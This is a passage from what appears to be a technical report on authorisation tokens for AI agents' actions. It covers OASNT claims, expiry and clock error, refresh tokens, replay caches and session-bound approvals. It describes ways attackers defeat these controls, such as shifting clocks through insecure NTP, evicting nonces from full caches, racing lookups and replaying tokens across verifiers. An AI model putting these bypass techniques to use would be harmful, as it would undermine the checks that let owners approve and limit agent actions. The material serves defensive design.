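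The cryptography adds very little delay. In a test on one machine, a call through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct call with an ordinary token. The test used software in place of a real authenticator and excluded the time a person needs to read and approve a request, which would be far longer. Yu and colleagues compared SUDP with ten other designs, using their own definitions and the public documentation. They found that two of the ten partly bound an approval to a specific operation and the other eight did not.

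### OASNT

OASNT puts action and display digests into a token that an agent can carry. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after at most six months, not a standard. The IETF's public document index, the datatracker, lists a companion draft on enforcement, *OASNT-ENFORCE* (Thallapelly, 2026), as an individual submission with no IETF stream. The design is still changing. Two weeks after the companion draft first appeared, Thallapelly posted a version with an optional claim for grouping tokens that come from one human confirmation.

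The owner's phone acts as the issuer. It displays the action, obtains the approval and signs the token with a key in its secure hardware. These are the main claims:

| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| `adg` | Digest of the canonical action |
| `dsp` | Digest of the text on the owner's screen |
| `rqf` | Digest of one HTTP request, including its body (optional in the token, but required when the verifier authorises a particular request) |
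| `jti` | Nonce |
| `exp` | Expiry time |
| `cnf` | Hash of the phone's public key |

Here the `cnf` claim identifies the phone that signed the token, rather than the agent's key as in DPoP. The verifier looks up the phone's key among those it has enrolled. None of the 13 verification steps requires the agent to prove that it holds a key, so whoever presents the token first can use it. However, a thief gains little from a token that permits only the transfer the owner wanted.

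The absence of an audience claim matters more, because the request digest covers the path of the address and an identifier for the organisation, but not the host name. If two payment services have both enrolled the owner's phone and use the same paths and identifiers, each could accept the same token once, because each keeps its own record of nonces. Thallapelly leaves coordination between verifiers to another layer.

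The verifier records the nonce only after all the other checks have passed, much as an IPsec receiver moves its window only after the integrity check. Otherwise an attacker could use up a genuine token's nonce by sending a damaged copy ahead of it. SUDP's custodian instead deletes $r$ even if a later check fails. SUDP requires an authenticated channel between the owner's device and the custodian, which should keep outsiders from exploiting this.

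A payment service can interpret a transfer, so it can recompute the action and display digests. A proxy in front of the service often receives only HTTP requests and can't determine which action a request represents. The Thallapelly draft on enforcement allows such a proxy to check only that both digests are present and that the signature covers them. The proxy must still recompute the request digest from the exact bytes it will forward, so reordering the fields in the body causes a refusal even though the payment is the same.

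This strict comparison catches any change made after the phone signed, but not a mismatch that existed before. Suppose a faulty program shows the owner a transfer of 500 dollars to acct_9 but has the phone sign the digest of a request for 5,000 dollars to acct_7. The proxy would forward the request, because the request digest matches and the proxy cannot interpret the other two digests. Thallapelly's draft forbids operators from presenting this check as full verification. It expects the program that prepares the approval screen to derive the text from the actual request, and the component that executes the action to check the action digest again.

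## Expiry windows and clock error

A token bound to one action, one holder and one recipient can still be used too late. For example, a restarted agent might present its unused token for an invoice that the owner has already paid by hand. The usual remedy is an expiry time, but how well it works depends on how closely two machines' clocks agree and on when the verifier checks the token during a long job.

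### Three times in a token

Jones defines three time claims for JSON Web Tokens, each a number of seconds since the start of 1970.

| Claim | Meaning | Rule for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| `iat` | Time of issue | None, though the verifier can use it to work out the token's age |
| `nbf` | "Not before", the start of validity | Refuse the token before this time |
| `exp` | Expiry | Refuse the token at this time and afterwards |

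The expiry (`exp`), not-before (`nbf`) and issued-at (`iat`) claims are all optional, and a token without `exp` never expires unless the deployment adds its own rule. Because clocks differ, Jones allows verifiers some leeway on `nbf` and `exp`, usually no more than a few minutes.

A server may also reject a new token if the issuer's clock is slightly fast, because the token appears to come from the future. The OpenID Foundation's *Implementer’s Guide* to FAPI 2.0, an OAuth profile for high-security uses, reports that a difference of a few hundred milliseconds can be enough to cause this. FAPI 2.0 therefore requires authorisation servers to accept an `iat` or `nbf` up to 10 seconds ahead of their own clocks, and to reject one more than 60 seconds ahead. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, permits leeway on `exp` but gives no rule for an `iat` in the near future. The issue-tracker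 report *the iat claim and clock skew issues* describes this gap.

### How long a 60-second token lasts

The acceptance window is the longest real time after issue during which a verifier may still accept a token. Suppose the issuer gives the token a lifetime $L$, the verifier adds a leeway $g$, and each clock is within $\varepsilon$ of true time. The issuer's clock is ahead of true time by $a$ and the verifier's by $b$, and either may be negative.

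The issuer creates the token at true time $t_0$. Its clock reads $t_0 + a$, so it writes an expiry of $t_0 + a + L$. At a later true time $t$, the verifier's clock reads $t + b$, and the verifier accepts the token as long as

$$t + b < t_0 + a + L + g$$

Rearranging gives the token's real age:

$$t - t_0 < L + g + (a - b)$$

The right-hand side is largest when the issuer's clock is as fast as it can be ($a = \varepsilon$) and the verifier's is as slow as it can be ($b = -\varepsilon$). The acceptance window is therefore

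$$W = L + g + 2\varepsilon$$

With a lifetime of 60 seconds, a leeway of 30 seconds and clocks within 2 seconds of true time, $W = 60 + 30 + 4 = 94$ seconds. The preprint *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) contains a machine-checked proof of the same bound without leeway, for short-lived reservations.

If the errors run the other way, the verifier starts refusing the token after $L + g - 2\varepsilon$, or 86 seconds. A leeway of $2\varepsilon$, here 4 seconds, would therefore be enough to prevent clock error from shortening a token's lifetime. The other 26 seconds only make every token last longer. A leeway of three minutes would extend the window to 244 seconds, about four times the lifetime the issuer set. The issuer's operator may not know this, because leeway is set on the verifier.

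This makes very short lifetimes hard to use. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a preprint, proposes single-use tokens that last 300 to 800 milliseconds. With the clocks and leeway above, the verifier could still accept a 300-millisecond token 34 seconds after issue. With no leeway, it could refuse the token from the moment of issue, because the two clocks may differ by 4 seconds. Such lifetimes make sense only if the issuer and the verifier share a clock or keep theirs within a few milliseconds of each other.

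The formula fails if a clock is off by more than $\varepsilon$. Suppose an issuer whose clock is an hour fast creates a 60-second token at 10:00, with an `iat` of 11:00 and an `exp` of 11:01. A verifier with the right time and FAPI's 60-second limit refuses the token until 10:59, then accepts it, so a thief who keeps the token for an hour can use it. The limit is still useful because honest agents are refused immediately, and somebody will probably investigate.

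A verifier can also set its own limits. RFC 7523, a standard for using JSON Web Tokens with OAuth, lets a server reject an `exp` unreasonably far in the future or an `iat` unreasonably far in the past, as *clock sync and FAPI2 baseline* quotes it. A payment service that refuses tokens issued more than two minutes ago is protected if an issuer mistakenly sets lifetimes of a day.

### Turning back the verifier's clock

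An attacker who sets the verifier's clock back by an hour makes every token that expired in the past hour valid again. The 94-second window becomes 3,694 seconds. Tokens that the agent has already used may work again too, if the verifier deleted their nonces when they expired. Setting the clock forward makes the verifier refuse valid tokens and accept tokens that should not be valid yet.

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on digital clocks, Nasrullah and Anwar (2025) call clock jumps "time travel" and distinguish them from "time warping", where the clock runs at the wrong speed. If a verifier's clock runs at half speed, a token with a 60-second lifetime stays valid for two minutes, and a monitoring program has no jump to detect. They consider attackers who have physical access to the machine, can run privileged software on it, or control a network device between it and its time server. Someone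 with privileged access to a verifier could probably switch off the expiry check, so attacks over the network matter most here.

Attacks that shift a machine's clock are practical. Most machines set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which in its plain form does not authenticate the server. *The Impact of DNS Insecurity on Time* (2020) demonstrated that an attacker can shift a machine's clock without being on the path between the machine and its time server. The attacker corrupts the address lookup so that the machine gets its time from the attacker's servers. The attack also worked against Chronos, an enhancement to NTP designed to withstand some malicious servers.

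*Time-Based State-Management of Hash-Based Signature CAs for VPN-Authentication* (2025) combines several defences in a design for issuing certificates. The machine uses Network Time Security, which authenticates the time server, and consults three servers instead of one. It also runs a timer that measures elapsed time, and checks the date on its clock against it. A mismatch, such as the date going back an hour while the timer counts ten minutes, indicates a problem.

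A timer of this kind relies on a monotonic clock, which counts time since the machine started and never runs backwards. The count begins at an arbitrary moment, so a verifier can't compare it directly with an `exp` that another machine wrote. But while the verifier still trusts its time source, it can store the true time alongside the count, and later add the elapsed time to get the current time. Changing the system date after that doesn't affect the expiry check. When the issuer and verifier run on the same host, they can use the monotonic clock alone. Santos-Grueiro's prototype does this on one host, but uses synchronised clocks when the two services run on separate machines.

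A monotonic clock doesn't help if the time was already wrong when the verifier stored it, and its count resets after a restart. It can also run at the wrong speed. Nasrullah and Anwar describe an attack in which someone with physical access shines a laser on the quartz crystal that drives the clock.

### Checking freshness without the time

When a verifier doesn't trust its clock, it should refuse payments and other actions that can be delayed with little harm until it gets the time from a trusted source. If it can reach the issuer, it can ask whether the token is still valid, and the issuer can check the expiry against its own clock. Otherwise, the verifier can use a challenge. Working-group slides from the IETF (2016) describe one for small devices that are often offline. The device sends the client a nonce, and the issuer includes it in a new token.

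The issuer can't have created the token before the device chose the nonce. If the device accepts an answer only within 60 seconds by its own timer, the token is at most 60 seconds old. This limit depends on the speed of the timer, not on the date on either machine. The drawback is that the client must be able to reach the issuer while the device waits.

A token can also carry a duration instead of an expiry date. The "exi" claim, designed for devices without synchronised clocks, gives a lifetime that the device counts from when it first receives the token. A thief can therefore hold the token for a month before presenting it, and the countdown starts only then. The device must also remember every expired token, or it would start a new countdown when one was presented again. In the 2020 thread *Requested review for IANA registration in draft-ietf-ace-oauth-authz*, the reviewer Brian Campbell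 called this an "unbounded memory growth problem" and suggested requiring a sequence number alongside the lifetime. The device can then remember the highest number among its expired tokens and treat any token with a lower number as expired too.

### A deployment that waits for a build

At two o'clock, the lead of a software team approves the deployment of a new version. The agent must first build it, which takes 20 minutes, and then replace the version that customers are using. The token's lifetime starts when the token is issued, but the verifier could check the token when the agent queues the job, when the job starts, or when the new version is about to go live.

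Under the rule "valid at start", the verifier checks the token once, at two o'clock. A 60-second token is enough, but the formula then limits only the time of the check. The new version can go live up to 94 seconds plus 20 minutes after the token is issued. If the build hangs and somebody restarts it the next morning, the new version goes live long after the token expired. Checking when the job is queued is weaker still, because the wait in the queue adds to the delay.

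This can happen without anybody choosing it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), a preprint, warns that a token may authorise the preparation of work that later commits (makes its effect lasting) without checking the token again. Santos-Grueiro examined how two widely used agent toolkits handle approved actions and found that neither LangChain's approval component nor the OpenHands toolkit rereads the approval policy when the tool runs, so an expiry in that policy would have no effect after the initial check.

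"Valid at commit" moves the check to the last moment at which the system can still hold back the effect. For the team, this is just before the new version replaces the old one. The token must last through the build, so the lead might give it 30 minutes, during which a thief could also use it. The alternative is two tokens, one for the build and another that the agent requests when the build has finished. The second can be short-lived, and its action digest can cover the finished program, which did not exist at two o'clock. But someone, or a policy service, must be available at twenty past two to make the second decision.

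"Renew while running" replaces the long token with a series of short leases. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) defines a lease as a grant that holds until a stated time, and credits the idea to Gray and Cheriton (1989). The agent might hold a two-minute lease and ask for a new one every minute. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), each protected action needs a single lease that is valid at that moment and covers the whole action, so an agent can't combine two narrow permissions. Both 2026 papers are preprints.

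| What happens | Valid at start, 60-second token | Valid at commit, 30-minute token | Renewed two-minute leases, checked at commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The build takes 20 minutes | Deploys | Deploys | Deploys |
| The build hangs until morning | Deploys | Refuses | Refuses, if renewals stop after a set total |
| The issuer learns after 10 minutes that it should stop | Deploys | Deploys, unless the sink also asks the issuer | Refuses |
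| The issuer is unreachable from minute 15 to minute 25 | Deploys | Deploys | Refuses at minute 20 |

Renewal is useful only if the issuer reconsiders the decision each time. If it signs a new token whenever the agent asks, the agent effectively has one long-lived token. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a preprint about agents that run on a schedule, the owner grants a long-lived delegation, and the system uses it to create a short-lived one for each cycle. Before every cycle, the agent's system fetches the current policy, which may have changed since the last run.

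Leases also need the check at commit, because a worker may keep working after its lease has lapsed. *Pollard* (2026), a preprint on controlling agents' spending, uses leases to reserve part of a budget, and when a lease expires, another worker may claim that part. If the original worker finishes anyway, the system reports the result separately, because its guarantee covers only workers that kept their leases to the end. In the deployment, a slow agent and its replacement could both try to go live, so the release service has to refuse the one whose lease has expired.

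Expiry should therefore be checked at commit for any action that could do harm if it happened late. The check and the change have to happen as one step, or the token could expire between them. The whole action doesn't have to finish before the token expires. If the new version goes to 50 servers over ten minutes, and an expiry stops the rollout at the thirtieth, customers could be left with two incompatible versions. It's better to decide in advance whether the rollout is one action, checked once before the first server, or 50 actions that can safely stop between any two.

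### Choosing a lifetime

The lifetime has to cover the delay between issue and the check. If honest work takes up to $d$ to reach the check, the worst combination of clock errors won't cause a refusal as long as

$$L \geq d - g + 2\varepsilon$$

The 500-dollar transfer normally reaches the payment service within seconds, so 60 seconds is generous. The time the owner takes to answer doesn't count, because the issuer creates the token only after the approval. For the deployment under "valid at commit", a team that allows builds of up to 28 minutes needs a lifetime of at least 1,654 seconds, or about 27.6 minutes, with the leeway and clocks above.

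A token lifetime longer than necessary mostly benefits a thief. If an agent always holds a current token and somebody copies it at a random moment, the copy has on average half its lifetime left, plus any leeway allowed for clock error. Cutting the lifetime from an hour to a minute reduces that average from 30 minutes to 30 seconds, before leeway. This helps against a thief who needs time, such as one who collects tokens from yesterday's logs, but much less against a program that uses each stolen token immediately.

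Shorter lifetimes also mean more renewals. An agent that works for eight hours needs eight one-hour tokens or 480 one-minute tokens. If each renewal independently has a one in a thousand chance of failing, and the agent doesn't retry, the chance of at least one interruption is 0.8% with one-hour tokens and 38% with one-minute tokens. Renewing halfway through the lifetime leaves time to retry. But if the issuer is down for two minutes, every agent with one-minute tokens will still stop.

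When people have to make the renewed decisions, each one takes up their attention. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a preprint, argues that asking too often causes fatigue and leads people to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions, while asking too rarely leaves old permissions in force. A very short lifetime can therefore weaken control if an owner tired of prompts gives the agent a standing permission. The preprint also notes that a token may stay valid after its task is finished, so the system should end the permission with the task and use expiry as a fallback.

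Some systems don't require any limit on token lifetime. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025), also a preprint, found that A2A, a protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another, recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't enforce them. Developers have a reason to choose lifetimes of hours for agents that pause and resume, but a stolen token then works for just as long. It is also a mistake to let a delegated token outlast the permission it came from. *AgentCap* (2026), another preprint, prevents this by requiring that a derived token expire no later than its parent.

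### Refresh tokens

In the Drift breach, short-lived access tokens would have given little protection, because the intruder could exchange the stolen refresh tokens for new access tokens. A refresh token may last for months. By contrast, a thief who copies only a five-minute access token, perhaps from a compromised payment service, can use it for at most five minutes plus the leeway allowed for clock error.

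Short-lived access tokens limit how long access continues after the authorisation server cancels a refresh token. The agent or thief can use the current access token until it expires, but can't get another.

*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700), published by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues in 2025, gives the current advice on refresh tokens. It describes them as attractive targets because each one represents everything the user granted to the client. An authorisation server must first assess the risk and decide whether to issue a client a refresh token. If it does, it must limit the token to the permissions and services that the user agreed to. For public clients, which can't keep a secret, it must either bind the token to the client's key or replace it at every use. Refresh tokens should also expire after a period of inactivity set by the server.

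An inactivity limit expires forgotten tokens, but a thief who uses a stolen token every day keeps access unless there is also a limit on the total duration. The original OAuth 2.0 standard sets no such limit and describes refresh tokens only as typically long-lasting. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), an Internet-Draft, separates the two limits and has the server send both to the client. In its example, the user grants access for 10 days, and the client must use its refresh token at least every 7 days.

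| Event | Refresh token's remaining time | User's authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| First issue, day 0 | 7 days | 10 days |
| Refresh on day 2 | 7 days | 8 days |
| Refresh on day 7 | 3 days | 3 days |
| First refresh attempted on day 8 | Expired, so the server refuses | 2 days |

On day 7, the server shortens the refresh token's lifetime from the usual week to three days, because Watson forbids it to outlast the user's ten-day authorisation. The same rule applies to access tokens. Without it, a client could get a one-hour access token in the last minute of the tenth day and use it for 59 minutes after the authorisation had ended.

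A firm limit will sometimes interrupt an agent working in the background while its owner is away. Watson suggests that the client warn the user before the expiry date, or that the server let the user extend the authorisation from a settings page. This inconvenience is reasonable for a standing permission such as reading a calendar. An approval for a single transfer shouldn't come with a refresh token, because the agent would use it to obtain more tokens for a payment that the owner approved once.

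### What expiry leaves open

None of these limits caps how many times an agent can use a token before it expires. A program that makes 20 calls a second could present the 60-second token 1,880 times in its 94-second window, and every copy would pass the expiry check. Halving the lifetime to 30 seconds would still allow 1,280 calls. For this reason, Xu and colleagues store an execution budget in the authorisation record, separately from the start and end times, and *AgentCap* gives each token both an expiry and a number of permitted calls. The verifier can check an expiry against its clock, but it has to keep a record of earlier calls to enforce a budget.

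## Replay caches

A replay cache is a verifier's record of the nonces it has already accepted. Expiry times keep this record small, because the verifier can delete a nonce once its token would fail the expiry check. Most failures come from deleting nonces too early or from running several verifiers with separate records.

### Checking and recording in one step

When the agent presents its token for the 500-dollar transfer, the verifier should work in this order:

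1. Check the issuer's signature.
2. Compare the action digest, the holder and the recipient with the call.
3. Check the expiry time.
4. Insert the nonce into the cache with a single operation that fails if the nonce is already there.
5. Let the payment go ahead only if the insertion succeeded.

The verifier inserts the cache entry after the other checks, for the same reason as in OASNT, and before the payment, because a second copy could arrive while the payment is in progress. If the verifier crashes just after the insertion, the supplier may go unpaid, but that is usually easier to fix than a double payment.

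Suppose a developer writes step 4 as two operations, a lookup and then an insertion. Two workers of the same agent send the same token at almost the same moment:

| Moment | Request from worker A | Request from worker B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verifier looks up the nonce and finds nothing | |
| 2 | | Verifier looks up the nonce and finds nothing |
| 3 | Verifier inserts the nonce | |
| 4 | | Verifier inserts the nonce again |
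| 5 | Payment goes ahead | Payment goes ahead |

The gap between lookup and insertion may last less than a millisecond, but an attacker can hit it by sending hundreds of copies of a request at once. If the verifier combines the two steps into a single operation, only the first copy can be inserted. A database column that rejects duplicate values has this effect, as does a lock that the verifier holds during both steps. MIT's *Replay cache file format* describes the second approach in software for Kerberos, a widely used login protocol, which takes an exclusive lock on the cache file for every access.

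AP2 is a payment protocol in which agents pay with signed permissions called mandates. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* notes that AP2 doesn't require verifiers to reject a mandate that has already been used. In the preprint's simulation, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none of the replays, and one that also recorded nonces and checked the context stopped all of them. The design made this result almost certain, since the simpler verifier couldn't recognise a copy. The full set of checks took about 3.8 milliseconds on average at 10,000 transactions a second, though the simulation used a mock merchant.

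The cache should store the signed nonce, not the text of the token or a hash of that text. *Chai* (2026), a preprint on automated searches for cryptographic mistakes in software, describes a system that rejected a revoked token in its usual encoding but accepted another encoding of the same bytes. A replay cache that compares the text of tokens would have the same flaw. An attacker can't change the nonce this way, because the signature covers it.

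### How long and how many

A nonce has to stay in the cache for the acceptance window $W$, which was 94 seconds for the 60-second token. If the verifier accepts $\lambda$ tokens a second and keeps each nonce for $W$, the cache holds about

$$N = \lambda W$$

If a replay cache keeps each nonce for a 94-second window and the service accepts 500 tokens a second, the cache holds 500 × 94 = 47,000 nonces. At 16 bytes per record, as in the Kerberos cache file, they would take up about 750 kilobytes. The calculation should use the highest rate sustained for a whole window, not the daily average, and should leave out refused tokens because they don't add entries.

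A token lifetime of one day would raise the number of entries to about 43 million, and the verifier would have to keep the entry for a token without an expiry time forever. Leeway also uses memory, and the 30 seconds in the example account for 15,000 of the 47,000 entries.

The verifier can also add its leeway to each token's expiry time and delete the nonce when the verifier's clock reaches that time. The deletion and the expiry check then use the same clock, so a constant error in that clock does no harm. If the verifier deletes the nonce at the expiry time, without adding the leeway, a used token will work again for the next 30 seconds.

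A token dated in the future can be replayed if the cache drops its nonce before the token expires. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification* gives an algorithm that rejects tokens older than a set window and keeps each nonce for the same window after its first use, but doesn't check for future dates. Suppose the window is 60 seconds and a token dated 10:10 arrives at 10:00. Its age is negative, so it passes. The cache drops the nonce at 10:01, but the token continues to pass the age check until 10:11.

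*Recognition Without Enforcement* (Leong, 2026) reports a related flaw in a prototype that checks agents' records and tool calls. A record dated ten minutes in the future passed the freshness check because its calculated age was negative. Only an authorised signer or someone with the signing key could exploit this. The prototype now rejects anything dated more than five seconds in the future.

### When the cache is full

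A fixed-size cache needs a rule for when it fills up with nonces that are still valid. It can refuse new tokens, or it can discard old entries and risk accepting the tokens they recorded a second time.

Chio is software that stands between an agent and its tools. Its central component, the kernel, can attach a signed nonce to each decision to allow a call, and the kernel checks this nonce before the tool runs. By default, the nonce lasts 30 seconds and the cache in memory holds 16,384 entries. The highest rate at which every entry can stay for its full 30 seconds is

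$$\frac{16{,}384}{30} \approx 546 \text{ per second}$$

Above that rate, the cache has to discard entries for nonces that are still valid. In the source code, the function that records a nonce first looks for an existing entry. If it finds one less than 30 seconds old, it reports a replay. Otherwise it inserts the nonce and reports that it is new. When the cache is full, the insertion removes the oldest entry without checking whether it has expired. The kernel therefore accepts a nonce a second time if its entry has been removed. The tests published in the same file never fill the cache, so they wouldn't reveal this.

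At 1,000 calls a second, an entry stays in the cache for about 16 seconds, which leaves up to 14 seconds for a replay. Each nonce is tied to one agent, tool and set of arguments, so a replay can only repeat the same call, but repeating a transfer sends the money twice. An attacker who controls an agent with permission to make a harmless, fast call could also make thousands of those calls to push a payment's entry out of the cache.

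Most firms' agents will never reach 546 calls a second, but longer windows lower that limit. With the 94-second window from the transfer example, 16,384 entries would be enough for only 174 tokens a second. An operator can increase the capacity or connect a durable store, which receives each nonce's expiry time so that it can keep the record long enough. The larger gap in practice may be that Chio doesn't require nonces unless the operator turns them on.

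Another cache, whose source code is on the Rust documentation site docs.rs, holds 10,000 entries and, like Chio, discards the oldest first.

Tempo's *TIP-1009*, a blockchain specification, instead rejects a new transaction if recording it would overwrite an unexpired one. Transactions expire within 30 seconds, and the designers planned for 10,000 a second, so the cache is a ring of 300,000 slots. Overload therefore delays payments rather than repeating them, although an attacker who can fill the ring can block everyone else's transactions. Delay is the better failure for payments, and an operator is also more likely to notice it.

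### After a restart

In Kerberos, a client obtains a ticket from a central server and may use it repeatedly until it expires. With each use, the client also sends an authenticator, which contains its name and the current time, encrypted with a key that only the client and the application server share. The application server refuses an authenticator whose time differs from its own by more than an allowed amount, such as five minutes. If the server loses its replay cache in a restart, it must refuse all requests until that amount of time has passed. The wait is meant to ensure that authenticators used before the restart are too old to be accepted again.

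*RFC 4120* (Neuman, 2005) requires the application server to remember every authenticator it receives within the allowed clock skew, unless it has another suitable defence against replay, such as a challenge. If the server loses this record, it must reject all requests until that interval has passed. The time check works in both directions, so with a five-minute allowance, an authenticator from a client whose clock is five minutes fast stays acceptable for ten minutes. A cautious server would therefore wait ten minutes before accepting requests again.

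For the transfer, the equivalent rule is to refuse everything for 94 seconds after a restart. If tokens include a signed issue time, the verifier can instead refuse only tokens issued before the restart. If the issuer's and verifier's clocks are each within 2 seconds of true time, the verifier should add 4 seconds to its restart time before comparing. New tokens then work almost immediately, and agents with older ones have to request replacements from the issuer.

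Another method is to record the nonces the issuer creates and delete or mark each one when an agent uses it. AttestoPhoenix, a library for DPoP servers, stores the nonces it issues in a shared database. If two requests present the same nonce, only one succeeds, and the other receives an error. The server refuses any nonce that isn't in the database as "unknown". Losing the whole database therefore causes refusals, whereas losing an ordinary replay cache allows old tokens to be replayed. However, the issuer and the verifier must share the database, which also has to hold nonces that agents never use.

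TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS, offers both kinds of record. In an ordinary connection, the server sends a fresh random value before the client sends any application data, so replaying an old recording fails. A returning client can save time by sending "early data" in its first message, along with a ticket from a previous connection. An attacker can copy that message and send it again. The original standard, RFC 8446, describes three defences: single-use tickets, recording clients' first messages, and freshness checks.

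Halfrost's *TLS 1.3 0-RTT and Anti-Replay* explains that a server using single-use tickets can keep a database of all outstanding valid tickets. A server that records first messages is keeping an ordinary replay cache. The newer specification, IETF's *RFC 9846*, also advises clients not to use a ticket for more than one connection, because observers could link the connections.

### Several verifiers

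TLS requires, at minimum, that each server instance accept the same early data at most once, so several servers can still accept it once each. If the firm runs three verifiers with separate caches, an attacker can present the 500-dollar token to each one, and the supplier receives 1,500 dollars.

A token can also be accepted twice without an attacker. If a load balancer sends each request at random to one of three verifiers with separate replay caches, two copies of a token reach different verifiers with probability 2/3. An agent that resends its token after a timeout would then usually pay twice, provided both copies arrive before the token expires.

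Attesto, a related library, has a check meant to prevent this mistake. It won't start with a local cache if it detects other machines in its cluster, unless the operator has explicitly accepted the risk. The check covers only machines that the runtime has connected to each other, so it would probably miss independent copies behind a load balancer.

Every route to the same action also has to use the same replay cache. Neuman requires services that share a Kerberos identity to share a replay cache or use protocols that don't need one. Otherwise, an attacker could record an authenticator sent to one service and replay it to another.

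*Chai* found a current replay flaw in a widely deployed identity service that uses SAML, a standard for passing signed login confirmations between organisations. One login path kept track of used confirmations but another didn't, so a single captured confirmation worked repeatedly on a running deployment. The service's SAML library left replay protection to the code calling it, and the applications behind the service never received the confirmation, so they couldn't check it for reuse.

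The most direct remedy is a shared database in which every verifier inserts its nonces. This adds a network round trip to each call, which may take a quarter of a second or more between distant continents. If the database is unreachable, the verifiers have to refuse calls. Giving each region its own copy avoids the delay but reopens the race if the copies exchange new entries only after accepting them. If that exchange takes two seconds, an attacker has that long to reuse the token in another region. A failover can also reopen the race if the main database stops before copying its latest entries to the standby.

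Routing by nonce avoids the shared database. The load balancer hashes the nonce and uses the result to choose a verifier, so every copy of a token reaches the same one. This works until the number of verifiers changes. If the balancer divides the hash by the number of verifiers and uses the remainder, going from three verifiers to four assigns three quarters of all nonces to a verifier that has no record of them. A verifier that takes over nonces from another needs the old verifier's entries, or it must refuse tokens issued before the change. When a verifier fails, the balancer must not send its tokens to one that lacks its records. For verifiers in different regions, it may be simpler for the issuer to name one region in the token's audience field.

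A public ledger can serve as the shared record for payments that take place on it. EIP-3009, an Ethereum proposal, lets a payer sign an authorisation with an amount, a payee, a validity period and a random nonce. Anyone may submit it to the contract that holds the payer's balance. The contract checks that the payer hasn't used the nonce before, marks it as used and moves the money, all in one transaction. If the transfer fails, the ledger also undoes the mark. A verifier with a separate payment service can't easily keep its nonce record consistent with the payments, because one operation may fail after the other has succeeded.

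The ledger protects only the payment, however. A merchant who checks the signature and delivers a digital product before the transaction is final might deliver twice for two copies of one authorisation but be paid only once. The contract also keeps each used nonce permanently, so its storage keeps growing. A newer Ethereum Improvement Proposal avoids this growth for short-lived transactions by using a ring, like Tempo's, and freeing each slot after the transaction's deadline.

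Few tests of agent systems cover these problems. Leong presented 452 used tokens to the prototype a second time, and it refused them all. In another test, the prototype rejected all 150 signed records whose nonces it had already accepted, before they reached the language model.

These results show that the basic check works, but 452 passes are little more evidence than a few, because a deterministic check that passes a few times will usually keep passing. The test presented each token again immediately and in a single process, so it did not cover expired entries, restarts or separate caches. Leong lists simultaneous requests among the untested conditions and says production use would require durable counters. *APEX* (2026), a preprint on payments by agents, similarly claims only partial protection against double settlement, and only on a single machine.

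### Responding to a detected replay

The simplest response is to refuse the call. This protects the payment but doesn't help an honest agent that lost the first acknowledgement and still doesn't know whether the supplier has been paid. A specific error helps somewhat. AttestoPhoenix distinguishes used, expired and unknown nonces, and the agent can infer from "used" that an earlier request passed the check, but not that the payment succeeded. The agent may therefore ask the issuer for another token, and Xu and colleagues found that the new token passes checks on individual tokens. The section on retries describes records that prevent this.

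Test results can also look better than they should when refusals of legitimate retries are counted as blocked replays. The simulation of AP2 reported no false positives, but its definition of a replay includes repeated requests from a badly configured agent. In ordinary use, some of the requests it counts as successfully blocked would come from agents that were only checking what had happened to an earlier request.

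The verifier can return the stored result of the first call instead of rejecting the repeated one. Neuman gives application servers this option when the network may deliver duplicates. Alternatively, the client can create a new authenticator for each retry. *APEX* accepts a retry with the same key and rejects a duplicate that conflicts with the original.

Storing results takes more memory. If each result is 2 kilobytes, 47,000 of them take 94 megabytes. The verifier should also confirm that the request comes from the original holder, because otherwise a thief with a copied token could read the result. If the first call is still running, the verifier has no result to return yet.

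The harshest response to a replay is to revoke related tokens, as some servers do with refresh tokens. Under refresh-token rotation, the server replaces the refresh token each time the client uses it, and all the tokens that descend from one login form a family. *NEBULA* (2026), a preprint, specifies a rotation scheme in which the server treats the return of an old token as proof that two parties hold the same credential. The server can't tell which one is the thief, so it revokes the whole family and raises an alert.

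This can harm an honest client that loses its connection:

1. The client sends refresh token R1.
2. The server marks R1 as replaced, creates R2 and sends it.
3. The connection drops, and R2 never arrives.
4. The client sends R1 again. The server detects reuse and revokes the family, including R2.

The user then has to log in again. If the client is an agent working overnight, it stops until morning.

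*NEBULA* offers a grace period, which is off by default. If the server receives R1 again within this period and nobody has used R2, it revokes R2 and issues a replacement. The period starts when the server first replaces R1, so retries can't extend it. They also can't extend the family's overall deadline.

However, a thief with R1 can pass the same test by using it within the period and before the client uses R2. The server then gives the thief a working token and revokes the one the client holds. A period of a few seconds would cover most dropped connections and leave a thief little time, but a program that watches for new tokens could still exploit the period.

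When a token that covers a single payment is replayed, the verifier usually shouldn't revoke the agent's other tokens. A used token has little value to a thief, but it may remain in a log for months. If replaying it revoked everything the agent holds, anyone who found it could shut the agent down. The verifier can avoid this by checking the expiry first and refusing expired tokens without revoking anything. Within the acceptance window, it should refuse the copy and alert the operator. An exact copy is stronger evidence of theft in systems like DPoP, because an honest client that follows the standard's advice won't send the same proof twice.

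## Single-use, time-boxed and session-bound approvals

A replay cache limits each token to one call, which works for a payment but not for a programmer who wants an agent to rerun the same tests all afternoon. An approval can instead cover several calls, but then the verifier needs a rule for when to stop accepting it.

### The rules as tests

After checking the signature, the action, the holder and the recipient, the verifier can apply up to three more tests:

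- **Uses remaining.** The count $u$ must be above zero. If it is, the verifier subtracts one in the same step.
- **Time.** The current time $t$ must satisfy $t_1 \le t < t_2$, where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the start and end of the approval.
- **Session.** The call must come from the session that the approval names, and that session must still be open.

A standing "always allow" rule applies none of these tests. A capped approval, such as "five times within ten minutes", combines the first two. The table compares the rules for an agent that makes six calls a minute from approval onwards, assuming perfect clocks.

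| Rule | Test | Most calls in ten minutes | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use | $u > 0$, starting from 1 | 1 | None |
| Time-boxed, ten minutes | $t_1 \le t < t_2$ | 60 | None |
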